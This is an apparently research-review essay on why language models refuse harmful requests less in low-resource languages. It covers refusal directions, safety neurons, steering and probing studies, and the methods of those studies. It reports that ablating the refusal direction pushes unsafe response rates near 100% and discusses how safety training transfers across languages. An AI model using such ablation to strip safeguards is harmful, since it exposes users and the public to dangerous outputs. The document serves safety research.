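Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, so a harmful prompt may not lie far enough along the refusal direction to cause a refusal. They measured this with a silhouette score, which compares how close each prompt is to its own group with how close it is to the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are completely separate, and 0 means they overlap.

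English had the highest score in all three models, but the scores don't explain the failures in Yoruba. In Llama, Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, so the model appeared to separate harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba. Yet it gave unsafe answers to 83% of the Yoruba requests and 3.5% of the German ones. Qwen showed the same mismatch. Wang and colleagues point out that the score also rises when groups are tightly packed, as the harmful Yoruba prompts were. Their explanation depends on how far harmful prompts lie along the refusal direction, which the score therefore measures poorly.

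A comparison of refused and answered prompts supports the explanation better. The activations for harmful prompts that the models answered lay between those for harmless prompts and those for harmful prompts they refused. When the researchers shifted the activations for the answered harmful prompts towards those for the refused ones, the models refused at least 75% of these prompts in each of six languages (German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese). They did not report this test for Yoruba.

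### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

One language is little evidence about low-resource languages in general, so Ivanova repeated the experiments in Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. The table shows unsafe response rates after suppressing the refusal direction from each source language.

| Source of the direction | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
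| No intervention | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English and Belarusian directions work across languages, while the Bashkir direction has almost no effect on English. The last two columns are harder to interpret. The Tajik direction left the rate on Tajik unchanged at 92%, so the high rate is not evidence of a strong effect.

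Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the change by the largest increase that was possible:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The English direction raised the Tajik rate by only seven percentage points, but that removed 89% of the few refusals that remained (Δ = (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920) = 0.89). The Belarusian direction has a Δ of 0.56 in Tajik and 0.13 in Bashkir, its only weak result.

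The correction is unstable near the ceiling because its denominator, the share of requests the model initially refused, becomes very small. In Tajik, the model initially refused only 8% of requests, about 46 of 572. An error of two percentage points in the final rate therefore changes Δ by 0.25 in Tajik, compared with 0.02 in English. Δ also has a maximum of 1 in every language, but its minimum is −before / (1 − before), which is −0.05 for English and −11.5 for Tajik.

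When Ivanova suppressed Bashkir's supposed refusal direction in Bashkir, the model refused more often. Compliance fell from 88% to 72%, which is too large a drop to be sampling error, so the subtraction used to find the direction had probably picked up something other than refusal. The reported Δ of −1.30 is a poor guide to the size of the drop, since the same drop in Belarusian would give −0.21.

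Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusals in any of the four languages. This is too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised the Belarusian rate from 25% to 72%, a Δ of 0.63. The Belarusian rate started far enough below the ceiling for that Δ to be meaningful, so the Tajik subtraction must have captured part of what drives refusal.

Strengthening the English direction avoids the ceiling, because a high starting rate of unsafe answers can still fall. The rate fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. The declines in Bashkir and Tajik were a little over half of the starting rate, about the same proportion as in Yoruba with Gemma.

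Neither study reports how many harmless requests the models refused after the direction was strengthened, so the results show that the direction can cause refusals in these languages, but not that it makes the models good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Ivanova also tested only one model, and checked the translations with some knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi but without being fluent in them.

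### How can a shared link work in only one direction?

The English direction controls refusals in Bashkir, but the Bashkir direction does not control them in English. Because one shared mechanism can produce this pattern, the pattern does not prove that the two languages use different mechanisms.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and refusal depends only on the first in both English and Bashkir. In English, harmful prompts average 4 higher than harmless ones on the first number and the same on the second, so the English arrow is (4, 0). In Bashkir, the model barely detects the harm, so harmful prompts average only 0.5 higher on the first number. They average 2 higher on the second because the two groups differ mainly in something unrelated to harm, such as topic. The Bashkir arrow is therefore (0.5, 2).

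Suppressing the English arrow completely removes the first number, which drives refusal, so refusals stop in both languages. The Bashkir arrow has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with that number's direction, so suppressing it removes about 6% of the number (the square of 0.24) and would hardly change English refusals. The direction has the same effect on refusal in both languages, but it can't be located from the Bashkir prompts because they barely activate it.

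The most plausible reading of the two studies is that languages largely share the link from concept to refusal, but that harmful text in languages the model handles poorly doesn't activate it. Strengthening the refusal direction supplies the signal that Bashkir text fails to produce and restores many refusals. The model may still represent the harm elsewhere, since Aziz and colleagues found that harmfulness often remains decodable in lower-resource languages.

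This interpretation leaves some results unexplained. Over 40% of the Bashkir and Tajik requests still drew unsafe answers after the signal was strengthened. The added signal may have been too weak, or the later steps may work less well in those languages. The layer at which the signal appears may also matter. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it. The two were more similar around layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction was most similar to the English one around layers 20 to 25. Information about harm that becomes available after the model's answer is determined may come too late to cause a refusal.

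The separation between harmful and harmless prompts tracked refusal much more closely in this model than in the earlier study. The silhouette scores were 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.09 for Yoruba, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. Ranking the languages by unsafe response rate gives the same order, except that Tajik and Bashkir are swapped.

### Directions that are not parallel

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found little sign of parallel directions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how much of the English arrow, r_en, reappears in the arrow for another language, r_L:

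retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

The retained share equals the cosine similarity of the arrows multiplied by the length of r_L relative to r_en. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine was 0.46 and the Swahili arrow was 59% as long as the English one, so the retained share was 27%. This was by far the highest result. For direct translations in Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the other 11 model-language combinations were all below 10%, and six were negative.

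Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite the translated requests to fit local culture and usage. The directions computed from the rewritten and literal versions had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, so more natural wording did not bring harmful prompts closer to the English direction. Stilted translations alone can't explain the gap.

This is evidence that the models fail to recognize harmful prompts in these languages. The researchers read it as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm, but it supports that conclusion less well. As in the example with two numbers, an arrow can miss the refusal direction because the prompts don't activate that direction, even if activating it would cause a refusal. The researchers couldn't test whether it would because they didn't intervene on the models. Their main figures also come from layer 16 alone, and Ivanova's results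 suggest that the right layer can vary by language. In Amharic, the models split words into many small fragments, which may also distort the activations.

### Does the link stay shared all the way to the answer?

Some evidence from a model built for Indian languages suggests that refusal isn't driven by the same direction in every language. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The harmfulness direction, however, was nearly the same in all six languages in the middle of the network, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. The English vector was much longer, at 37 compared with 22 to 25 for the others, so harm registered more strongly in English.

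They calculated a separate refusal direction by comparing the model's activations when it refused with those when it answered. This direction was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer. Wang and colleagues derived their "refusal direction" from harmful and harmless prompts, so it corresponds more closely to the harmfulness direction here, and the two findings don't contradict each other. On this account, languages mainly share the signal that leads to refusal, and the model produces the refusal itself later and in a different way.

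Strengthening the harmfulness direction throughout the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in the Indian languages, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Strengthening a random direction by the same amount made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. The effect is therefore specific to the harmfulness direction and mostly limited to harmful requests.

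The languages appeared to share less in the last part of the process. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most strongly associated with harm. In the middle of the network, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language, but in the last layer it shared at most two. The average overlap, measured as shared experts divided by all experts on either list, fell from 0.43 to 0.03, which is what chance would produce.

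This could explain how a model detects harm in two languages and refuses in only one. The evidence is a correlation, and the researchers call this a candidate mechanism. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before answering, and 90–95% of the characters in that reasoning were in the English alphabet even when the request was in an Indian language. Some of what the languages share may therefore depend on the model working in English.

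A single refusal direction is a simplification even within one language. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to distinguish refusal latents shared across several categories of refusal from those specific to one.

### Shared safety neurons

A direction is a pattern across a whole layer, but other researchers have looked for the individual neurons that produce refusals. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched the attention layers for each language's safety neurons, which they defined as those that matter most when the model refuses harmful requests, excluding any that matter as much for ordinary requests. Shared safety neurons, those that a language has in common with English, make up less than 0.3% of the neurons examined.

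The researchers switched off the shared neurons to test whether these neurons contribute to refusals. In Qwen3-8B, the average unsafe response rate on MultiJail in languages other than English rose from 22.1% to 34.0%. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 23.1%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 35.1% to 40.7%, compared with 36.5% when random neurons were switched off.

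The shared neurons therefore contribute to refusal, though only modestly in Llama. Switching off all of each language's safety neurons had a far larger effect, raising Llama's average across languages from 31.5% to 67.5%. Refusals in other languages thus seem to depend considerably on neurons not shared with English, although Zhang and colleagues describe the shared neurons as a backbone on which those refusals strictly depend.

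Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Bridges Safety?* that refusal depends on how signals pass from layer to layer, so individual neurons are the wrong unit to study. They looked for pairs of MLP neurons in neighbouring layers that were active together on harmful requests, or in which changing one neuron changed the other. Disrupting the pathways shared with English raised Qwen3-8B's unsafe response rate on MultiJail from 43.9% to 79.0%, while disrupting random pathways barely changed it. The effect was again smaller in Llama, where the rate rose from 43.9% to 53.7%.

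### What did targeted training achieve?

Both groups then trained only the neurons or pathways they had identified in English. The neurons made up 0.51–0.57% of the model's parameters, and the pathways 0.46–0.71%. Both groups used supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests with safe answers, in English and in translation. The table shows average unsafe response rates on MultiJail, including the rates after training an equal number of random neurons or pathways for comparison.

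| Method and model | Before | Targeted training | Random parts of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 2.2% | 13.1% |
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Neurons, Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 8.8% | 19.5% |
| Pathways, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Pathways, Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| Pathways, Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 8.3% | 26.9% |

Targeted training worked best in every case, but its advantage over training random parts depended on the model. Training random parts achieved almost nothing in Qwen3-8B, while in Llama it achieved 63% of the improvement from training the safety neurons and 85% of that from training the safety pathways. Most of the gain in Llama therefore came from the training examples rather than the choice of parts.

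The starting rates depend heavily on the test setup. Llama's starting rates on MultiJail are about ten times the rate Neuwinger and colleagues found, so comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

Some of the largest improvements were in low-resource languages. On AdvBench-x, another translated set of harmful requests, Miao and colleagues lowered Llama's rate from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali. The method trains on examples translated into the target languages, so these results are not zero-shot.

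Both groups also tested transfer by leaving one language at a time out of the training. When Zhang and colleagues left out Bengali, Llama's unsafe answers in Bengali still fell from about 66–73% to 13–15%, depending on the test. Miao and colleagues left out each of five languages in turn with Gemma, and the average rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The training can evidently reduce unsafe answers in a language it doesn't include, although in these tests it included several other languages.

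The neuron method was much less reliable with English examples alone. It lowered Llama's average on MultiJail from 31.5% to 11.0%, but raised Gemma's from 10.9% to 23.5% and Qwen's from 19.9% to 21.7%. These increases suggest that updating English safety neurons is not enough to improve every language that shares some of them.

One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues trained all of the English safety neurons, including those that other languages don't use. The model could then learn from English examples largely through the English-only neurons, as happened with the English-only signs of harm in the toy model. English-only training did carry over to other languages in *One Anchor for All*, where it updated only neurons that English shared with at least one other language. The two studies used different models and data, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause.

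*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) also found only moderate overlap between the safety neurons for different languages, but intervening on those identified in one language could still make the model safer in others.

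## When a model fails to refuse, is the concept missing or unused?

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English, it may have missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway, and the reply looks the same in both cases. Aziz and colleagues argue that models mostly recognise the harm and fail to act on it. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that models get worse at recognising harm in low-resource languages. The dispute makes sense only if a model can recognise harm without refusing.

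### Can a model recognise harm without refusing?

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the prompt format adds a marker after the request. Models refused much less when the researchers removed this marker, which suggested that refusal often forms there.

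They then examined the requests that models had handled wrongly. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were close to those for harmful requests it refused, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to those for harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the request therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt seem to reflect whether the model will refuse.

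Each position gives its own direction, and in Llama 2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Strengthening either one made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm and allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. For harmless requests, strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

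The researchers posted a summary on LessWrong, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, where a reader objected that "No" is an answer to this question and not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction makes a model produce words that express refusal, which can be "No" in one context and an apology in another. In Zhao and colleagues' slides, the same direction also turns "Certainly" into "No" for a harmful request. An answer of "No" is therefore poor evidence of whether the model represents the request as harmful. The switch to "Certainly" is better evidence, because a direction that only triggered refusal words would not produce it.

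Training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal, so a model can stop refusing such requests while still recognizing them as harmful. *HARC* (2026) uses the same two positions to measure harmfulness and refusal. This makes it a serious possibility that models still recognize harmful requests in Swahili, though it doesn't show that they do.

### The case that the concept is unused

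Aziz and colleagues tested three models on translations of the same requests into 23 languages. The table shows how many they refused.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
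| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The researchers computed a single direction from harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages. Removing it from the activations at a middle layer nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests in Qwen and cut the refusal rate to below 15% in Gemma and Llama, so these refusals depend on that direction. They then scored prompts in every language along it. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, and the lowest values were still far above chance. The models therefore carried information that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, even in languages where they seldom refused.

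Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses (say, above 5).

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swahili | 3, 4, 4.5, 6 | 0, 1, 1.5, 3.5 | 1 of 4 |

The scores separate harmful from harmless Swahili requests well, with the harmful request scoring higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs (AUROC 0.94). The model still refuses only one of the four harmful requests because its threshold is too high for Swahili. Lowering the threshold to 3.75 would make it refuse three of them and still answer every harmless request.

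Aziz and colleagues tried this kind of recalibration with a classifier that uses the scores. One or two harmful examples and as many harmless ones in the target language were often enough to find a useful threshold. A classifier built from ten high-resource directions beat a random direction calibrated on the same examples, so the examples alone don't explain its success.

They then used the classifier to steer the model, strengthening the direction for prompts it labeled harmful and removing the direction for the rest. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, refusals of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. Without any target-language examples, the method still helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama less selective about which requests it refused.

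A misplaced threshold explains only part of the problem, though. The classifier had correctly flagged 68% of the harmful requests that Qwen still didn't refuse, but strengthening the direction failed to produce a refusal. In Amharic, Qwen failed to refuse 52% of all harmful requests even after the classifier had flagged them and the researchers had strengthened the direction. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier missed. A low refusal rate can evidently have different causes in different models.

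*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* makes a stronger claim in its title and abstract than in its conclusion. In the abstract, the researchers write that the representation is present but the calibration of the safety decision fails to transfer, although they end with the milder claim that recalibration can repair some failures. In the conclusion of the current version, they write only that a "complete absence" of information about harm can't explain many of the failures, and they concede that the scores can weaken as well as shift. This is compatible with a partly degraded concept, although they still call the representation "intact" in the body of the paper.

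### The case that the concept is degraded

The harmless prompts in this test were everyday instructions, which differ from harmful requests in topic and vocabulary. A classifier could separate the two by detecting alarming words, without representing what the user wants. Researchers call harmless prompts like these easy negatives, and those that resemble harmful requests hard negatives.

For these, Balani and Panda used *XSTest*, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) designed to catch models that refuse too much. It has 250 safe questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also has 200 unsafe questions, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example by replacing the process with a person.

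Balani and Panda trained a linear classifier on English activations alone and applied it to machine translations in nine languages. The table shows its AUROC for seven of the ten languages, including English.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy negatives | Qwen2.5 7B, hard negatives | Aya Expanse 8B, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
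| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The results with easy negatives reproduce those of Aziz and colleagues. With hard negatives, the classifier does much worse in exactly the three languages that Balani and Panda class as low-resource, while its AUROC in Spanish, Vietnamese and Arabic is between 0.96 and 0.99 in both models.

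This undermines the inference from a high AUROC to an intact concept. It also suggests another reason recalibration works, since a good threshold can make even a weak signal useful. The signal is still present in Swahili and Telugu, where the classifier scores an unsafe question above a safe one almost four times out of five. Amharic is the only language where little of the signal remains, and the 95% confidence interval for Qwen's AUROC there, from 0.496 to 0.601, includes chance.

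### Could translation or tokenization explain the fall?

Poor translations might have blurred the difference between safe and unsafe questions. To check, Balani and Panda translated the questions back into English and measured how closely the wording matched the original using chrF, a score from 0 to 100. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Mandarin and Swahili both scored about 62, but their AUROC fell by 0.035 and 0.204 respectively. After adjusting for chrF, a language's resource tier still correlated with the fall in AUROC at about 0.7 in both models (p = 0.04 and 0.03).

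Tokenization is harder to rule out. Qwen uses about 1.1 tokens in Mandarin for each word of the English original, but 8.2 in Telugu, and splitting words into so many fragments may make their meaning harder to recover. When Balani and Panda adjusted for tokenization as well, the correlation with resource tier dropped to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, and neither figure was statistically significant. The effect of tokenization was not significant either once they adjusted for tier, and nine languages are too few to separate two factors that vary together.

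The Hindi results suggest that tokenization isn't the whole cause. Qwen splits Hindi slightly more finely than Amharic, yet the AUROC fell by only 0.069 in Hindi, compared with 0.416 in Amharic. Aya doesn't allow the same comparison, because it splits Hindi only about half as finely as Amharic. A tokenization problem would explain why the signal of harm is weak in these languages, but it wouldn't support the claim that the concept is intact, because the signal would still be weak.

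### How far can one trust the hard negatives?

Balani and Panda incorrectly describe XSTest's 200 contrast prompts as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote these prompts as the unsafe part of the test. The mistake is probably only in the description, because Balani and Panda treat these 200 prompts as harmful and the other 250 as harmless. If both sets had been safe, the AUROC would have measured something other than harm.

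The two tests differ in their harmful requests as well as their harmless prompts. The easy test takes its harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of blunt commands, while the hard test uses XSTest's unsafe questions. Some of the fall may come from the hard test's harmful requests being harder to recognise.

Translation errors may affect the results more than chrF suggests. Fifty of the 250 safe questions depend on an English double meaning or figure of speech, such as killing time or buying a can of coke. A word-for-word translation can turn such a question into nonsense or a real threat. Translating it back word for word restores the original English, so the translation gets a high chrF score even though the meaning has changed. Other safe questions require the model to recognise Minecraft or James Bond, and a model that can't do so in Amharic lacks a fact rather than a concept of harm. The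 high test scores in French and Spanish show that the test can still work after translation, but both languages are close to English and have good translation systems.

A more basic problem is where the classifier reads the activations. Balani and Panda say it targets harmfulness, but it reads the last token of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is represented. If the model refuses most unsafe questions in English and answers most safe ones, the classifier could learn to detect a coming refusal. There would be almost no such signal in Amharic, where Aziz and colleagues found that the same Qwen model refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. The low AUROC in Amharic may therefore partly reflect the fact that the model rarely refuses, whether or not it represented the harm a few tokens earlier. Balani and Panda themselves cite Doda (2026), who found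 that classifiers reading the final token miss evidence of danger from earlier in the prompt.

Aziz and colleagues also read the final token, but this strengthens their result. If answered harmful requests look more like harmless ones at that position, a high AUROC is harder to achieve. The two findings are compatible. For example, if harmless requests score around 1 and refused ones around 8, an answered harmful request that scores 3 is closer to the harmless group but still above nearly all of it.

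A low AUROC can also occur in English. Balani and Panda report that when Schwarz (2026) matched harmless prompts to harmful ones in topic and form, the AUROC of a simple direction fell from over 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69 in three model families. Few people would conclude that these models have no concept of harm in English. Some of what looks like a missing concept may be a limit of using a single direction to detect it.

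### Do local wordings change the result?

Oppong and colleagues propose a third account, in which models encode the meaning of a harmful request but don't pass it to the mechanism that refuses. In the four African languages they studied, harmful prompts mostly produced less than 10% of the refusal signal found in English, although the figure for Swahili in Llama was 27% (see the previous section).

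The native speakers' local rewrites of the requests lowered the share of the signal retained in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language, but never by more than about three percentage points. Some rewrites were slight. In one Swahili request about opening a fake bank account, only the word for "fake" changed.

The arrows from the centre of the harmless text to the literal and rewritten harmful requests were almost identical, which Oppong and colleagues take as a sign that models represent the meaning of both. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both arrows start from the same point. If the harmless centre is at (0, 0), the literal requests at (10, 1) and the rewritten ones at (10, −1), the cosine similarity is 0.98, even though the second coordinates are opposite. Anything that distinguishes both sets of harmful requests from the harmless text could make the arrows similar.

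The harmless prompts are a problem because their source varies by language. The English ones come from a dataset about prompt safety, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and the others from general instruction data. Each arrow therefore combines the difference between harmful and harmless text with the difference between two datasets. If the dataset difference varies by language, the arrows will diverge even when the model represents harm the same way in each language.

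The claim that models understand these requests also needs better support. Oppong and colleagues describe Mistral's reply to a Swahili request about selling stolen goods and write that the model clearly understands the language and the intent. But according to the note printed with that example, the model failed to understand the literal version and had only limited understanding of the rewritten one.

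Aziz and colleagues have stronger evidence on local wording. They tested their method on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in two forms of Indonesian and three regional languages. Native speakers wrote some of the requests about local dangers. The models refused 6% to 16% of the harmful requests when unmodified and 60% to 89% under the classifier's control. The classifier missed only 2% to 3% of the requests about sensitive regional subjects, so these models seem to detect harm despite local wording. But the harmless prompts were still everyday instructions, so alarming words could again explain much of the classifier's success.

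### What if the model does not understand the request?

A model can't judge whether a request is harmful if it doesn't understand it, and the counts above may include such cases as safety failures. Aziz and colleagues' judge counted garbled and irrelevant replies as failures to refuse, unless they clearly contained a refusal. Some of the replies counted as answers to requests in low-resource languages may therefore have been nonsense.

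The same confusion makes a model look safer when replies are counted differently. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests and a tool for fetching web pages. In the four smallest models (3 to 14 billion parameters), translating the request lowered the share of harmful answers, mainly for requests that the models failed to understand. When the researchers required these models to answer in Chinese or Hindi, an automated audit classed only 40% of the harmless replies as genuine refusals. In just over half of the harmless replies, the model cited trouble with the language or gave an unusable answer.

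Four of the larger commercial models, by contrast, fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but for harmful requests the rate rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo. A general inability to use the tool in Igbo can't explain that rise. In Igbo, the models still fetched the page less often for harmful requests than for harmless ones, by 22 percentage points compared with 56.5 in English, so they still distinguished the two to some extent. But each request contained a web address, so a model could fetch the page without understanding much else.

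### Why do the measures disagree?

All three studies of low-resource languages tested Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili and Amharic, so their results can stand side by side.

| Measure, Qwen2.5 7B | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Aziz and colleagues) | 22.9% | 4.4% |
| AUROC, easy negatives (Balani and Panda) | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| AUROC, hard negatives (Balani and Panda) | 0.786 | 0.561 |
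| English signal retained, literal translations (Oppong and colleagues) | −1.1% | −1.2% |

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. The retained signal depends on the average gap in score between harmful and harmless prompts, while AUROC depends on the gap relative to the spread of scores. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with standard deviation σ, then

AUROC = Φ(gap / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the gap in English is 10. A language with a gap of 1 and a σ of 0.5 retains only 10% of the signal, yet its AUROC is 0.92. A language with a gap of 5 and a σ of 10 retains half of the signal, but its AUROC is only 0.64. A model with a fixed threshold would rarely refuse in the first language, even though a recalibrated classifier would work well there.

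A silhouette score can be low even when one direction in a model's activations perfectly separates harmful from harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues used these scores to argue that models separate the two groups poorly outside English. But the scores use the distance between prompts across all of the thousands of numbers in an activation, most of which have nothing to do with harm. If two prompts from the same group are typically 20 apart and the groups differ by 5 in the harm direction, prompts from different groups are about √(20² + 5²) = 20.6 apart. The silhouette score is then (20.6 − 20) / 20.6, or about 0.03. The score of 0.05 that Ivanova found for Bashkir therefore doesn't rule out a usable signal of harm.

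But arithmetic can't explain the last row of the table. A negative figure means harmful prompts score slightly lower than harmless ones along the English arrow, which would normally put the AUROC at or below 0.5. Aziz and colleagues also used a difference between averages, at layer 15 instead of layer 16, and found AUROCs far above chance in every language. The layers are probably too close to explain this conflict. The prompts differ more, and the most plausible cause is Oppong and colleagues' mismatched harmless text. Their own Mistral results contain a similar conflict. A classifier trained on English gave harmful Swahili prompts a fairly high probability of being unsafe, but the Swahili arrow pointed slightly away from the English one.

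For Swahili and Telugu, the evidence fits a concept of harm that is both weaker than in English and underused. Amharic is the language in which these models most likely barely recognise harm, but fragmented words and poor translation also affect the Amharic results.

### Which experiment would decide?

The missing experiment would combine one side's hard negatives with the other's interventions. Native speakers of several low-resource languages would write pairs of requests that have nearly the same wording but differ in harm, without translating English idioms. The researchers would first have the model restate each request in English and set aside any it misunderstood. They would then measure harmfulness at the end of both the request and the prompt.

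The decisive step is to strengthen the English harmfulness direction by the same amount for every prompt, harmful or not. This raises all the scores equally, so it can't create a distinction that the model lacks. In the numerical example, adding 1.25 to every Swahili score makes the model refuse three of the four harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues' method doesn't test whether the model already has the distinction, because their classifier decides when to strengthen the direction and so supplies part of the distinction. Balani and Panda suggest strengthening the direction to see whether the separation recovers. The ranking of prompts can't change at the layer where they add it, so they would have to look for an effect in later layers or in the replies.

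| Result after strengthening every prompt equally | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests and answers their harmless counterparts | It recognised the harm, but the signal was too weak to cause a refusal |
| It refuses both about equally often | It can't tell them apart in that language, or does so in a way this direction doesn't capture |
| It refuses neither | The failure lies between the signal and the reply |

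The same pairs in English would serve as a baseline. If the model often confuses them in English too, its failure in Amharic is little evidence of a problem specific to Amharic. If it separates them in English but refuses both equally in Amharic, and measurements at the end of the Amharic request also show no difference, that would be strong evidence that the concept is missing.

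## Is a shared concept the best explanation, or would something simpler do?

When safety training in English changes a model's answers in Latvian, there are at least four possible explanations, each with different predictions. The model may use the same concept of harm in both languages. But the developer may already have trained it to refuse in Latvian, or the model may convert Latvian into something close to English. The training may also have made the model refuse more requests of every kind.

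### Did the model already have safety training in those languages?

A chat model's refusals in Thai are not evidence of transfer if its developer included Thai examples in safety training. OpenAI published the share of English in InstructGPT's tuning data, and Meta named the languages in which it tuned Llama 3 for safety, but neither reported how many safety examples it used in each language.

Differences in earlier training make it hard to compare models. Miao and colleagues trained two chat models on safety examples in high-resource languages only. Gemma 2 9B then gave unsafe answers to 1.2% of the requests in AdvBench-x, compared with 5.9% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B also gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests in MultiJail. The researchers conclude that safety training in high-resource languages doesn't reliably reach other languages without some examples in them. But Gemma may have done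 better because Google had already trained it in more of those other languages.

The same problem can go unnoticed in pretraining data. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2's data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. Out of two trillion tokens, that is still 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, and some of them may come from conversations in which someone refuses a request. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that even OLMo-2, which its developers trained on English data, has some accidental ability in other languages.

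Earlier safety training can't explain all transfer, though. The base models mGPT and BLOOM had no safety tuning, yet English preference tuning made them less toxic in many other languages. Comparing a model before and after tuning also excludes refusals it already gave, but it can't show whether the added refusals are new or restored.

### Does the model work in English internally?

If a model turns a Latvian request into something like English before judging it, training in English will carry over to Latvian. The two languages would still share a concept, but one shaped by English. Representations in the middle layers should then resemble those of English text. If the explanation holds in its strict version, a model that never learned English should have no concepts shared across languages.

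Wendler and colleagues tested the first prediction. They gave Llama 2 tasks such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese, and applied the model's final output step to its earlier layers. This method, called the logit lens, shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. The middle layers gave the English word "flower", and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last layers.

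Wendler and colleagues concluded that the model works with concepts rather than thinking in English, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because it was trained on so much English. The logit lens detects only the part of an activation that points towards words, and in the middle layers most of the activation pointed elsewhere.

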